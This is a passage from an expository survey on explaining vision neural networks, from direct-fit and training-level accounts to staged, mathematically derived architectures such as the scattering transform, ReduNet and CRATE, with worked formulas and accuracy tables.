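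They then replaced the sine wave with a wiggly function generated by a random walk and trained the same kind of network on points between −15 and 15. The network again predicted new points well, although the function followed no simple rule. Hasson and colleagues think real vision is more like this second case. With enough varied examples, nearly every new input lies within the range covered in training, so the network's inability to extrapolate matters less.

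Proponents of this view also cite an experiment in which researchers trained one architecture twice on the same photographs, once with correct labels and once with shuffled labels. Both networks learned all or nearly all of the training set, but only the one trained on correct labels could classify new images. The architecture, learning rule and objective were the same, so the difference in what the networks learned must have come from how the labels related to the images.

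Hasson and colleagues conclude that networks are "glass boxes", because people know exactly how they build and train them. They think that calling networks black boxes assumes that understanding must take the form of readable rules. They compare direct fit with evolution, which explains how organisms came to suit their surroundings without predicting which organisms will exist in a million years. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* applies the idea to animals that have only just begun to see, and describes the models as complex in their details but conceptually simple.

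Hasson and colleagues regard any readable feature that a researcher finds inside a network as mainly a property of the data. They would call a representation of the sine wave a by-product, present only because they had put a sine wave into the training set. This is a plausible account of where features come from. They also hold that the network doesn't use such rules to extrapolate, but it could still use the features in other ways. InceptionV1 probably has curve detectors because photographs contain curves, yet its circle and spiral detectors take their input from those curve detectors. The sine experiment can't show whether a network uses its features, because it tests only the network's predictions and doesn't examine its hidden layers.

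### Explaining visual areas by their task

Neuroscientists have used training-level explanation to account for the stages of visual processing in the brain. Signals from the eye pass through areas including V1, V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many cells respond to complex objects. Researchers had traditionally described the cells of each area one at a time. Daniel Yamins and James DiCarlo proposed a goal-driven approach, in which researchers choose an architecture roughly like that of the visual system, train a network with that architecture on a task the animal needs to perform, and compare its layers with the brain areas.

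In 2014, researchers reported that the top layer of a network optimised to recognise objects could predict how cells in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex respond to new images. It accounted for about half of the variance that a model could in principle explain. An intermediate layer best predicted responses in V4, the area before IT. The researchers used the brain recordings only to fit a weighted combination of the network's units to each cell, so the network had developed this resemblance while learning to recognise objects. Later studies of human brain scans found a similar order, with early layers matching early areas best.

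On this account, V4 has its properties because it is an intermediate stage of a system that must recognise objects. This explains the layer without having to label any single cell, but the explanation is coarse because it reveals little about which features V4 computes or how.

Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, report that some researchers praise such networks as the best current models of information processing in the brain, while others criticise them for what they fail to explain. Critics argue that a network can predict brain responses well yet have little in common with biological vision, and that the same networks account for almost no results from psychological research. Suppose one system recognises cats by shape and another by fur. In ordinary photographs, shape and fur nearly always occur together, so either system's activity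 would predict the other's. Only images that separate the two, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, would reveal the difference. The order of the layers therefore supports the idea that task and architecture shape the stages of a visual system, but it is weak evidence that two systems compute the same things at each stage.

### An equation for a layer's weights

Newer theory describes individual layers more precisely. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues proposed the neural feature ansatz. A later version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2024. An ansatz is a form that scientists assume for an answer and then test. According to this ansatz, a layer gives the most weight to the inputs that most affect the network's final output.

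The ansatz relates two tables of numbers. The first is WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix, with one row per unit and one column per input. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights on one input, so it measures how strongly the layer as a whole responds to that input. The off-diagonal entries show which inputs the units tend to combine.

The second table, G, is the average gradient outer product. For each training example, researchers calculate the gradient g, a list of how much the output would change if each of the layer's inputs rose slightly. They multiply every pair of entries in this list and average the products over all the examples. Each diagonal entry of G is then the output's average squared sensitivity to one input. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) interprets it as the input's importance. The ansatz is

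```
WᵀW  ∝  G^s
```

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and s is a power. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' 2022 version has s = 1, while *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses s = 1/2, the matrix square root.

Take a network with two inputs that has learned the function f = x1², which ignores x2. Its gradient is (2·x1, 0). If the training examples have x1 equal to −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, the calculation is

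```
x1 = ±1:     g·gᵀ  =  |  4   0 |
                      |  0   0 |

x1 = ±2:     g·gᵀ  =  | 16   0 |
                      |  0   0 |

average:     G     =  | 10   0 |
                      |  0   0 |
```

According to the ansatz, WᵀW must also be zero everywhere except in the top left corner. The bottom right entry is the sum of the squared weights on x2, which is zero only if every one of those weights is zero. So no unit in the first layer should have any weight on x2. The power s makes no difference here, but it does when both inputs matter. If G had 16 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the sums of the squared weights on the two inputs would be in the ratio 16 to 1 for s = 1, and 4 to 1 for s = 1/2.

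The relation holds after a single step of training from zero because every unit receives the same correction apart from a scaling factor, so each unit's weights become a multiple of one shared list, v. The layer now responds only to v, so the gradient for every example is also a multiple of v, and both tables are multiples of v·vᵀ. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, prove a version of this for convolutional networks, under some conditions on the later layers. Their version sums the gradients with respect to the patches a filter covers over all positions.

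The evidence for fully trained networks comes mostly from measurement. Researchers calculate both tables and correlate their entries, with a correlation of 1 indicating a perfect match.

| Trained network | Layers | Correlation | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, four tasks on photographs of faces | first | 0.970 to 0.998 | Radhakrishnan and colleagues |
| Fully connected, detecting rosy cheeks | first | 0.99 | Radhakrishnan and colleagues |
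| The same network | second to fifth | above 0.78 | Radhakrishnan and colleagues |
| Fully connected, 121 tasks on tables of data | all five hidden layers | median above 0.85 | Radhakrishnan and colleagues |
| AlexNet and VGG13, trained on ImageNet | every convolutional layer | above 0.9 | Beaglehole and colleagues |

These are high values for such a simple formula. The match must come from training, because the function a network computes doesn't guarantee it. As the first section explained, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. It also leaves G unchanged but changes WᵀW, so a network could compute the same function and violate the ansatz. Beaglehole and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, since the correlations were lower before training than after it.

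The ansatz can also help show what a network relies on. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, which it did with 90.79% accuracy. The diagonals of both tables showed that it relied mainly on the eyes. To check, the researchers pasted one person's lips onto every test face, and accuracy fell by only 3.66 points. When they replaced the eyes instead, it fell by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. The lipstick network described by Zhang and Zhu also ignored the mouth, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues could tell from the tables which part of the face their network used instead.

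An experiment without a neural network gives the best evidence that some features come from the data and the task. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples, using a fixed formula for similarity, so it normally learns no features. Beaglehole and colleagues fitted one to photographs of house numbers, calculated G for patches of the images, used G to reweight the patches, and repeated the process. The machine developed edge detectors like those in the first layer of a convolutional network. Such Gabor-like filters therefore seem to need neither backpropagation nor layers of units. So far, the data and the task explain edge detectors much better than they explain features as specific as a dog-head detector.

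There are limits to what the ansatz can reveal about a layer. WᵀW adds up contributions from all the units, and different sets of units can give the same total:

```
unit A = (1, 0)          unit C = ( 0.6, 0.8)
unit B = (0, 1)          unit D = (−0.8, 0.6)
```

A and B each respond to a single input, while C and D each mix both inputs. For both pairs, WᵀW is the identity matrix, so even a perfect match would not show whether each unit in a layer has one meaning or several.

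The formula also does not predict the weights from the architecture and the data alone, because researchers need the trained network to calculate G. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe the ansatz as heuristic, inexact and only partially explained by theory. According to *Emergence in non-neural models*, how closely the two tables match also depends on the architecture, the dataset, the initial weights and the training procedure.

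### The last layer, and layers as random draws

Another regularity appears in the last hidden layer of a classifier, just before the class scores. Simon and colleagues describe neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan and co-workers discovered in 2020. Towards the end of training, the activations for all training images of one class gather tightly around their average. The class averages also move as far apart as possible, so that every pair forms the same angle.

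A short calculation gives the angle. Subtract the overall average from each class average, so that the C resulting vectors add up to zero, and suppose that each has length 1. The squared length of their sum is then

```
0  =  C  +  C·(C − 1)·cos θ        so        cos θ  =  −1/(C − 1)
```

The first C comes from multiplying each vector by itself, and the rest comes from the C·(C − 1) ordered pairs of different vectors. With three classes, the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees. The vectors could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the cosine is −1/999, so the angle is just over 90 degrees.

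If an ImageNet classifier collapsed completely, a husky would be as far from an Eskimo dog in this layer as from a teapot, because the objective treats every wrong label as equally wrong. Later theory explains the arrangement by the usual loss together with weight decay, a small penalty on large weights. In this case, an explanation based on training predicts the geometry of a layer without anyone inspecting a unit. But the prediction is easiest for the layer closest to the loss. In earlier layers, the classes become better separated with depth, often at a regular rate, but this doesn't reveal which features separate them. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) proposes that the quantity G from the ansatz drives the collapse in those layers too.

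Florentin Guth and colleagues' more radical "rainbow" model of network weights treats the units of a layer as random draws from a single distribution. This distribution is characterised by a covariance matrix, which shows the directions in which the weights vary most, and a rotation, which aligns the layer with the output of the previous layer. In a wide enough layer, random differences between draws average out, so two networks with different weights can compute nearly the same function. Guth and colleagues measured these distributions in trained image classifiers, drew new weights from them, and found that the resulting networks performed about as well as the originals.

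If the model is right, what unit 55 detects may be a matter of chance, since another random draw would have produced a different unit 55 and an equally good layer. That conflicts with how researchers interpret curve detectors, although features could still exist as directions that the distribution favours. The model is also much less compact than a hundred lines of code. For a layer whose units each have 1,024 inputs, the covariance table has 524,800 distinct entries. Guth and colleagues found that a small number of directions accounts for most of the variation, which shortens the description, but researchers still have to measure those directions in a trained network.

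### How the two kinds of explanation could help each other

Simon and colleagues want to turn results like these into a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They agree with Hasson and colleagues that researchers can record every weight, gradient and training example in a network. The complexity of the interactions still makes networks hard to explain, so they look for laws about averages over many weights and examples, as physicists do for fluids and gases.

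One example concerns whether the middle layers learn anything. The researchers trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with only three. When they multiplied the 200-unit network's output by 0.1, its weights changed a great deal during training and gathered around the three directions that the other network used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Theorists call these the rich and lazy regimes. In the lazy regime, the network does its task with features close to the random ones it started with, so a researcher would find little in them to interpret. The architecture and data are the same in both cases, and the theory explains why the network learns features in only one of them.

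Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. Research on circuits relies on assumptions that nobody has derived, such as that features correspond to directions, that researchers can locate them in particular parts of the network, and that only a few matter for any one input. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. It could also explain how a circuit forms, which inspecting the finished weights doesn't reveal. In return, interpretability researchers give theorists specific phenomena to explain.

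This division of labour seems more sensible than choosing between the two. Simon and colleagues admit that their theory will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself, and point out that nobody can write down a formula that tells cats from dogs. They also list the definition of a "feature" among the open problems. For now, the theory is more useful for explaining why a layer favours some directions than for working out what those directions represent.

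### Whether partial descriptions can be useful

Lillicrap and Kording consider the obvious objection that networks, like gases, might have useful mid-level descriptions. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, and nobody could describe them all. But a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to predict how the air will behave for most purposes. Lillicrap and Kording concede that such descriptions of networks may exist, provided they are allowed to lose information, but consider the training recipe more promising.

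The argument from compactness shows that a short description must leave something out, but not that the omitted part is important for every question. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network with 5,000 units and up to 25 million connections. Its activity stays within six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to describe its state at any moment. That network is linear and its designers gave it a simple pattern of connections, so it shows only that size alone doesn't prevent a short description.

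Training can also make a network simpler. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to handle new ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the length of the shortest description of the network typically falls during this change. InceptionV1's curve circuit shows more directly that many weights don't always need a long explanation, because its plan is short.

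Temperature describes air well because the motions of individual molecules average out. In a classifier, thousands of small influences might instead add up to decide between a husky and an Eskimo dog. An explanation that covered only the ten largest would then sound convincing but often be wrong. Whether this happens probably varies between layers and between questions, and general arguments about compactness can't settle it.

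A fairer test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the network will do. *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks*, a post on a research forum, proposes that people use an explanation to predict how a network will respond to new images, how changing an image will affect its answer, and where it will fail. Their predictions would then be compared with those of people without the explanation. The post describes a study by Peter Hase and a co-author in which 32 students tried to predict a model's answers with the help of four kinds of explanation. Only one kind clearly improved their predictions, and it did so for tables of data but not for text. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them.

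None of the four methods examines circuits, so the study isn't evidence against circuits research. It does show that feeling one understands a model is poor evidence that one does, and this applies equally when the feeling comes from reading a hundred lines of training code.

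## The case for building vision models from stages derived in advance

Researchers who analyze circuits and theorists who study training both start with a network whose middle layers nobody designed. Supporters of staged models think this makes the layers needlessly hard to explain. If engineers derive each stage from a stated principle, they know what it does before it processes any images.

### Why an explanation made afterwards may be wrong

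Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong." If a second, simpler model always computed exactly what the black box does, nobody would need the black box. So a simpler model used as an explanation must differ from the original somewhere. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the computation itself.

Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most affected a network's answer, but they can explain very little. Rudin compares two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so neither explains its label. Mistakes can also stay hidden, as when a network for chest X-rays picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identifies the type of X-ray machine and not the condition of the patient's lungs.

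Rudin disputes the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, arguing that a finite dataset normally allows many models of nearly equal accuracy and that a large enough set of them probably includes one that people can follow. The best evidence comes from tabular data. In one Florida county, three if-then rules predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors.

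Images are harder, and Rudin concedes that nobody has a clear definition of interpretability for them. A short rule about three pixels would be useless. One proposal adds a prototype layer to the end of a network for recognising birds. The layer compares parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and the network's answer is a weighted sum of the similarities. These networks are about as accurate as the networks they were made from. But ordinary convolutional layers underneath still determine what counts as similar, and nobody has explained those layers.

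Rudin's argument applies most strongly to a second model that imitates the whole of the first, and less to an account of one circuit. The account of InceptionV1's curve detectors covers under 1% of the weights, which makes it incomplete but not false. The argument is therefore a good reason to prefer known stages where they work equally well, particularly in the high-stakes decisions Rudin discusses, but it doesn't show that reading circuits must fail.

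Researchers who build staged vision models also have their own aims. Stéphane Mallat's group wants networks simple enough to analyse mathematically but still accurate on large problems. C.-C. Jay Kuo's group points out that the optimisation behind backpropagation is mathematically intractable, and offers a reference design in which every weight has a formula. Yi Ma's group defines an objective for a good representation and derives each layer as a step towards optimising that objective.

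### The neocognitron and HMAX

Kunihiko Fukushima used this idea in 1980, before AlexNet, in the neocognitron, a network modelled on findings about the visual cortex. It alternates layers of "simple" cells, which each detect a pattern at one position, with layers of "complex" cells, which each respond if any of several neighbouring simple cells does. The pattern's exact position therefore matters less after each pair of layers.

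HMAX, which Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio introduced in 1999, has the same alternation. In its later versions, the first stage applies Gabor filters and the second takes the largest response among neighbouring positions and sizes. The third stage compares the result x with a stored patch p, using a formula such as exp(−β‖x − p‖²), which gives 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. The fourth takes the best match anywhere in the image.

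All four stages of HMAX have known functions, but the stored patches came from training images, often picked at random, and nobody decided what each patch should represent. Most later staged models also combine known operations with learned contents.

### The scattering transform

None of the filters in Mallat's scattering transform are learned. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) starts from two requirements. Shifting a handwritten digit slightly should leave its representation nearly unchanged, and a small bend should change the representation only a little. The representation must still respond to bending, because enough of it turns a one into a seven.

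The transform has three operations. A wavelet, which is a short wave-like filter, responds to changes in brightness of a particular size and orientation. The modulus removes the sign of the response. A smooth window then averages the result over a neighbourhood. To recover some of what the averaging destroys, the transform applies a second set of wavelets to the output of the modulus before averaging:

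```
first order:      S1  =   |x ⋆ ψ1| ⋆ φ
second order:     S2  =  ||x ⋆ ψ1| ⋆ ψ2| ⋆ φ
```

Here x is the image, ψ1 and ψ2 are wavelets, φ is the averaging window, and ⋆ means sliding a filter over its input.

A single row of pixels shows what each operation contributes. The row below contains a bright bar, and the filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right:

```
pixels          20  20  20 200 200 200  20  20  20
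filter output      0   0 180   0   0 −180  0   0       average  0
modulus            0   0 180   0   0  180  0   0       average 45

the same bar, one pixel further right
pixels          20  20  20  20 200 200 200  20  20
modulus            0   0   0 180   0   0  180  0       average 45
```

The average of the modulus is 45 in both of the bar's positions, although the filter outputs at its edges have moved. Without the modulus, the outputs at the two edges would cancel and the average would be zero wherever the bar was. A real window gives more weight to its centre, so the average stays nearly constant only for shifts much smaller than the window.

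Averaging also discards the bar's width. A bar one pixel wide gives 180 twice in a row and has the same average, 45. Applying the filter and modulus once more before averaging gives about 103 for the wide bar and about 51 for the narrow one, so the two bars differ at second order.

Bending and stretching explain why Bruna and Mallat chose wavelets. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves that extend across all of it, and the strengths of those waves don't depend on position either. But if someone stretches a fine pattern with 100 cycles across the image by 2%, it has about 98 cycles, and its strength moves to a different wave. The representation then changes as much as it would for an unrelated pattern. A wavelet responds to a broad band of frequencies that includes both 98 and 100, so its output barely changes. Bruna and Mallat give a bound for an image x and a deformed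 copy x′:

```
‖S(x′) − S(x)‖   ≤   C · m · ‖x‖ · ( t / 2^J  +  s )
```

C is a constant, m is the number of layers, t is the furthest any point moves, 2^J is the width of the window and s is the largest amount of local stretching. Widening the window reduces the effect of movement but not of stretching. The formula leaves out a small term for uneven stretching.

Bruna and Mallat also had a reason to stop at two orders. In a collection of ordinary photographs, with a 32-pixel window, the plain average held 44.6% of the signal's energy, the first order 45.3%, the second 8.9% and the third 0.6%. A layer with little energy can still matter. Adding the second order reduced errors on handwritten digits by about 30%, but adding the third hardly helped.

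On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of digits, scattering with a separate classifier had an error of 0.43%, against 0.53% for a convolutional network trained end to end. The gap was larger with only 300 training images, where scattering had an error of 4.7% and the convolutional network 7.18%. Scattering also set a record on a collection of photographed textures, with an error of 0.2%.

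Digits and textures suit the method because much of their variation consists of shifts, deformations and random repetition. Bruna and Mallat acknowledged that photographs of objects vary in ways that no list of such transformations covers, and they expected later layers to need learning. A linear classifier on fixed scattering coefficients has an error of 27.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, compared with 0.8% on the MNIST digits.

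### Scattering with a learned dictionary

ImageNet is a much harder test. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) fed scattering coefficients into a classifier like the last part of AlexNet and got only 42.0% top-1 accuracy, compared with 56.5% for AlexNet.

*Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) describes a network that closed that gap with a few small learned layers between the scattering transform and the classifier. Its top-1 error was 43.0%, against 43.1% for AlexNet. A version with a ten-layer residual network on top had a top-5 error of 11.4%, similar to that of the 18-layer ResNet-18. These hybrids show that the first layers of a good classifier don't need training, but they don't explain what the learned layers do.

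Zarka and colleagues therefore replaced the obscure layers with a known operation, sparse coding. It describes an input β as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary D, with coefficients α that are zero or positive. The coefficients minimise

```
½ · ‖D·α − β‖²  +  λ · (sum of the entries of α)
```

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries or large coefficients. The network approaches the minimum in 12 steps, each of which is one layer:

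```
α_next  =  max(0,  α + Dᵀ(β − D·α) − λₙ)
```

The difference β − D·α is the part of the input that the code doesn't yet reproduce. Multiplying it by Dᵀ measures how well each dictionary entry matches that part. The ReLU then removes weak matches, using a threshold λₙ that falls from layer to layer. For example, suppose β is 3 times one entry plus 0.4 times another at right angles to it. If the code starts at zero and the threshold is 1, one step gives the first entry a coefficient of 2 and the second a coefficient of 0.

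The dictionary has 2,048 entries, of which about 4% are active at a time. A learned linear map shrinks the scattering coefficients before they reach the dictionary. Backpropagation trains the dictionary, the map and the final classifier together.

| Classifier input, or full network | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering alone | 42.0% | 65.3% |
| Hand-designed descriptors (Fisher vectors) | 55.6% | 78.4% |
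| AlexNet | 56.5% | 79.1% |
| Scattering and sparse code | 59.2% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a second matrix free to differ from D | 62.8% | 83.7% |

The sparse code improves on scattering alone by 17 points, which is impressive for an operation defined by one equation. But the comparison with AlexNet makes the result look stronger than it is, because AlexNet was seven years old by then and ResNet-152, a much deeper residual network, had a top-5 accuracy of 94.1%. The final classifier also has two hidden layers of 4,096 units that were not derived in advance. With a linear classifier instead, top-1 accuracy fell to 51.6%.

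Each step uses D twice, once as its transpose Dᵀ. The last row of the table shows what happened when Zarka and colleagues let training choose a different matrix in place of Dᵀ. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points, but the output no longer minimised the sparse-coding objective, so the layers no longer did what they were built to do. The researchers kept the version with Dᵀ as their model despite its lower accuracy.

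Even in that version, the guarantee comes partly from measurement. The proof that 12 steps are enough requires a measure of overlap between dictionary entries to be below 0.5. In the trained network it was about 60, so the proof doesn't cover that network. Zarka and colleagues checked the output directly and found a relative squared error of only 0.02, so the layers do compute what they should.

The gap to more modern networks soon narrowed. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) described a network that matched ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (about 70% top-1 on ImageNet) with fewer layers and no learned biases. The network alternates fixed scattering steps with learned 1×1 filters, and each kind of step has its own purpose.

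The scattering steps separate the averages of the classes. Suppose a filter's output averages zero for two classes but has a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 3 for the second. A linear classifier can't use this difference in spread. If the outputs follow a bell curve, the average after a ReLU is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the two classes now average 0.40 and 1.20.

The learned steps gather each class around its average. They use soft thresholding, which moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount and sets small values to zero, removing minor variation within a class. Zarka and colleagues prove that the separating step can't make the best linear classifier worse. They also prove that the gathering step reduces variation if the data form bell-shaped clusters with sparse centres, a strong assumption about photographs.

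### Kuo's feedforward design

Kuo and colleagues calculate their weights without backpropagation. Their test case is LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for recognising digits.

The convolutional layers use the Saab transform, which needs no labels. The first filter in each layer measures the average brightness of a patch. Principal component analysis supplies the others by finding the pattern along which the remaining variation among patches is greatest, then the pattern at right angles to it with the next most variation, and so on.

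The transform then adds the same bias to every output, large enough to make all of them positive. For example, in patches of two pixels with brightness from 0 to 255, the only pattern left after removing the average is (−1, 1)/√2. The patch (20, 200) gives 127.3 and its mirror image gives −127.3, which a ReLU would turn into 0. The longest possible patch, (255, 255), has length 360.6, so a bias of 361 is always enough. With this bias, the outputs become 488.3 and 233.7, and the next layer can tell the two patches apart.

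This makes the layer easy to analyse, because the ReLU never changes anything. It also limits the network considerably, because the convolutional layers are now linear apart from the pooling between them, and several linear steps in a row can do no more than one.

The last three layers need labels. Kuo and colleagues divide the images of each digit into 12 clusters, which gives 120 "pseudo-labels". One might stand for a particular style of seven, for example. The first of these layers predicts the pseudo-labels with a linear formula fitted by least squares. The second predicts a coarser set of 84, and the third predicts the ten digits.

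| Design of LeNet-5 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All layers calculated | 97.2% | 62% |
| Convolutional layers calculated, the rest trained | 98.4% | 64% |
| All layers trained end to end | 99.9% | 68% |

The middle row shows where the accuracy goes. On CIFAR-10, the calculated convolutional layers cost four points and the calculated final layers another two. (The 99.9% is surprisingly high for this network. Bruna and Mallat's best result on the same digits was 99.57%.)

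Knowing where every weight comes from didn't make the calculated network robust. Very slight changes to the images, designed to make it give wrong answers, reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 2%. The trained network's accuracy fell to the same level under an attack designed for that network.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *From Two-Class Linear Discriminant Analysis to Interpretable Multilayer Perceptron Design*, take the idea further and give each unit a stated role. Their example has four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, with opposite quadrants belonging to the same class. The first layer has one unit for each side of each axis, and the second has one unit for each cluster:

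```
a = max(0,  x)        b = max(0, −x)
c = max(0,  y)        d = max(0, −y)

upper right  =  max(0,  a + c − 1000·b − 1000·d)
```

This unit gives 2 at the point (1, 1) and max(0, 1 − 1000) = 0 at (1, −1). The last layer only has to connect each cluster to its class. Lin and colleagues call such layers explicit rather than hidden, which is a fair description here.

However, the method has to estimate the clusters by fitting bell-shaped distributions to the training data. It also starts with a boundary between every pair of clusters, so 120 clusters would require 7,140 boundaries and 14,280 units before pruning. It is hard to see how this would work for the thousand classes of ImageNet, whose images don't cluster neatly by their pixel values.

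Kuo's group later abandoned the layout of a neural network. PixelHop, from 2020, applies Saab transforms to larger and larger neighbourhoods, uses the labels to reduce the number of features, and passes the result to a standard classifier. It reached roughly 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and an enhanced version reached about 76%, whereas residual networks had exceeded 93% in 2015. The group now calls its programme "green learning" and emphasises small models and low energy use as much as transparency. Those are advantages for simple tasks, but the accuracy is too low to show that calculated stages can replace trained ones for photographs in general.

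### ReduNet and CRATE

Yi Ma's group starts from the principle that in a good representation, images of one class should lie close together, in as few dimensions as possible, while the classes as a whole should spread over as many dimensions as possible. In 2021 Kwan Ho Ryan Chan, Yaodong Yu, Ma and others turned this principle into a network called ReduNet.

They measure spread by the coding rate, which is roughly the number of bits needed to store a set of vectors to within an error ε. For n vectors with d entries each, arranged as the columns of a matrix Z, it is

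```
R(Z)   =  ½ · log₂ det( I + d/(n·ε²) · Z·Zᵀ )

ΔR     =  R(Z)  −  Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) · R(Zⱼ)
```

Zⱼ contains the nⱼ vectors of class j. The objective ΔR, called the rate reduction, is large when the whole set takes many bits to store but each class by itself takes few.

Suppose two classes of equal size contain two-dimensional vectors, and ε² = 0.5. If every vector is (1, 0), the coding rate is ½·log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits for the whole set and for each class, so ΔR is zero. If the vectors in the second class change to (0, 1), the rate for the whole set rises to ½·log₂ 9 = 1.58 bits while the rate for each class stays at 1.16, so ΔR rises to 0.42.

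Each layer of ReduNet takes one small step of size η in the direction that increases ΔR. For a single vector z, the step is

```
z_next  =  z  +  η · ( E·z  −  Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) · pⱼ · Cⱼ·z )

E   =  a·(I + a·Z·Zᵀ)⁻¹            a   =  d/(n·ε²)
Cⱼ  =  aⱼ·(I + aⱼ·Zⱼ·Zⱼᵀ)⁻¹        aⱼ  =  d/(nⱼ·ε²)
```

followed by rescaling z to length 1. The matrix E expands the data, most strongly in directions that they hardly use. If 90% of the energy in the example lay along one axis and 10% along the other, the push along the second axis would be 3.3 times as strong. Cⱼ is largest in the directions that class j hardly uses, and subtracting its term shrinks the vector in those directions. The weight pⱼ is the estimated probability that z belongs to class j, since the label of a new image is unknown.

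Every matrix is computed by a formula from the previous layer's output, and each layer adds a correction to its input, as in a residual network. If the objective must also be invariant to shifts of the image, the matrices become convolutions. The theory therefore accounts for both residual connections and convolutions, which engineers had found by experiment.

ReduNet is a weak classifier. A network built this way had a reported accuracy of roughly 90% on MNIST, and nearly 98% after further training with backpropagation. Bruna and Mallat had exceeded both figures in 2012.

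CRATE, which the group introduced in 2023, keeps the principle but learns the matrices. It represents an image as a set of patches, like a vision transformer, and its objective is

```
R(Z)  −  Σₖ R(Uₖᵀ·Z)  −  λ · (number of nonzero entries in Z)
```

The matrices Uₖ describe a few low-dimensional subspaces in which the patches should be cheap to store. Each layer has two parts. The first compresses the patches towards these subspaces, and after some approximations it takes the form of attention, in which patches with similar projections move closer together. An ordinary transformer has three separate matrices for each such step, while the derivation of CRATE produces only one. The second part makes the result sparse, with a step much like Zarka and colleagues':

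```
Z_next  =  max(0,  Z + η·Dᵀ(Z − D·Z) − η·λ)
```

Yu and co-workers measured both quantities in trained networks and found that compression and sparsity mostly improved from one layer to the next. This is useful evidence because the layers could have learned to do something else.

The base version of CRATE, with 22.8 million weights, reached 70.8% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. A vision transformer of similar size reached 72.4% in the same comparison. In 2024 a larger version, CRATE-α, reached 85.1% after also training on a much bigger set of labelled images. Part of the gain came from relaxing the design's constraints, including letting a second dictionary differ from D, much as Zarka and colleagues had done. A related model from 2025, the Token Statistics Transformer, uses a form of attention that is derived from a similar objective and needs less computation. It reached about 80% without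 the extra images, one or two points below comparable transformers.

The newest derived architectures are close in accuracy to conventional ones of similar size. They are much more accurate than networks with calculated weights have been, but only CRATE's operations are derived from the theory, and its weights are still learned by backpropagation.

### Networks that group pixels

Clustering offers operations that are easier to picture. In *Neural Clustering based Visual Representation Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues describe FEC, a network that repeatedly groups similar parts of an image. It first divides a 224-pixel image into a 56×56 grid of small blocks. A pooling layer then assigns each block to the most similar of 28×28 starting cluster centres. The average of a cluster's blocks and its starting centre represents the cluster in the next layer. Two more pooling layers reduce the number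 of clusters to 14×14 and then to 7×7. Between the pooling layers, other layers use the same kind of clustering to pass information among blocks in a group.

| Network | Weights (millions) | ImageNet top-1 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEC-Small | 5.5 | 72.7% | 1,043 |
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 69.8% | 4,285 |
| FEC-Large | 28.3 | 81.2% | 342 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 79.8% | 1,206 |
| Swin-Tiny, a transformer | 29 | 81.3% | 631 |

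FEC loses little or no accuracy, though it is slower. Its groups often match whole objects or parts of objects, although Chen and colleagues trained it only on image labels. Anyone can trace which pixels belong to which group at each layer without using a second model to estimate the groups.

Knowing that FEC grouped a dog's ear with its head doesn't explain why it classified the image as a husky. FEC learns the features it uses to measure similarity, and ordinary learned layers transform those features between groupings. Chen and colleagues also found 49 final clusters too many for people to take in, so they merged them with a standard clustering program before displaying them. The simplest pictures of how FEC divides an image are therefore partly a product of this later merging.

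### Known operations with unknown contents

The most serious objection applies to every model that learns part of its contents. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes generic from specific interpretability. Generic interpretability means knowing what algorithm an architecture follows, whatever its weights. To have specific interpretability, we must know what the particular weights make the network compute. The paper classes networks built on sparse rate reduction, the principle behind CRATE, as generically interpretable.

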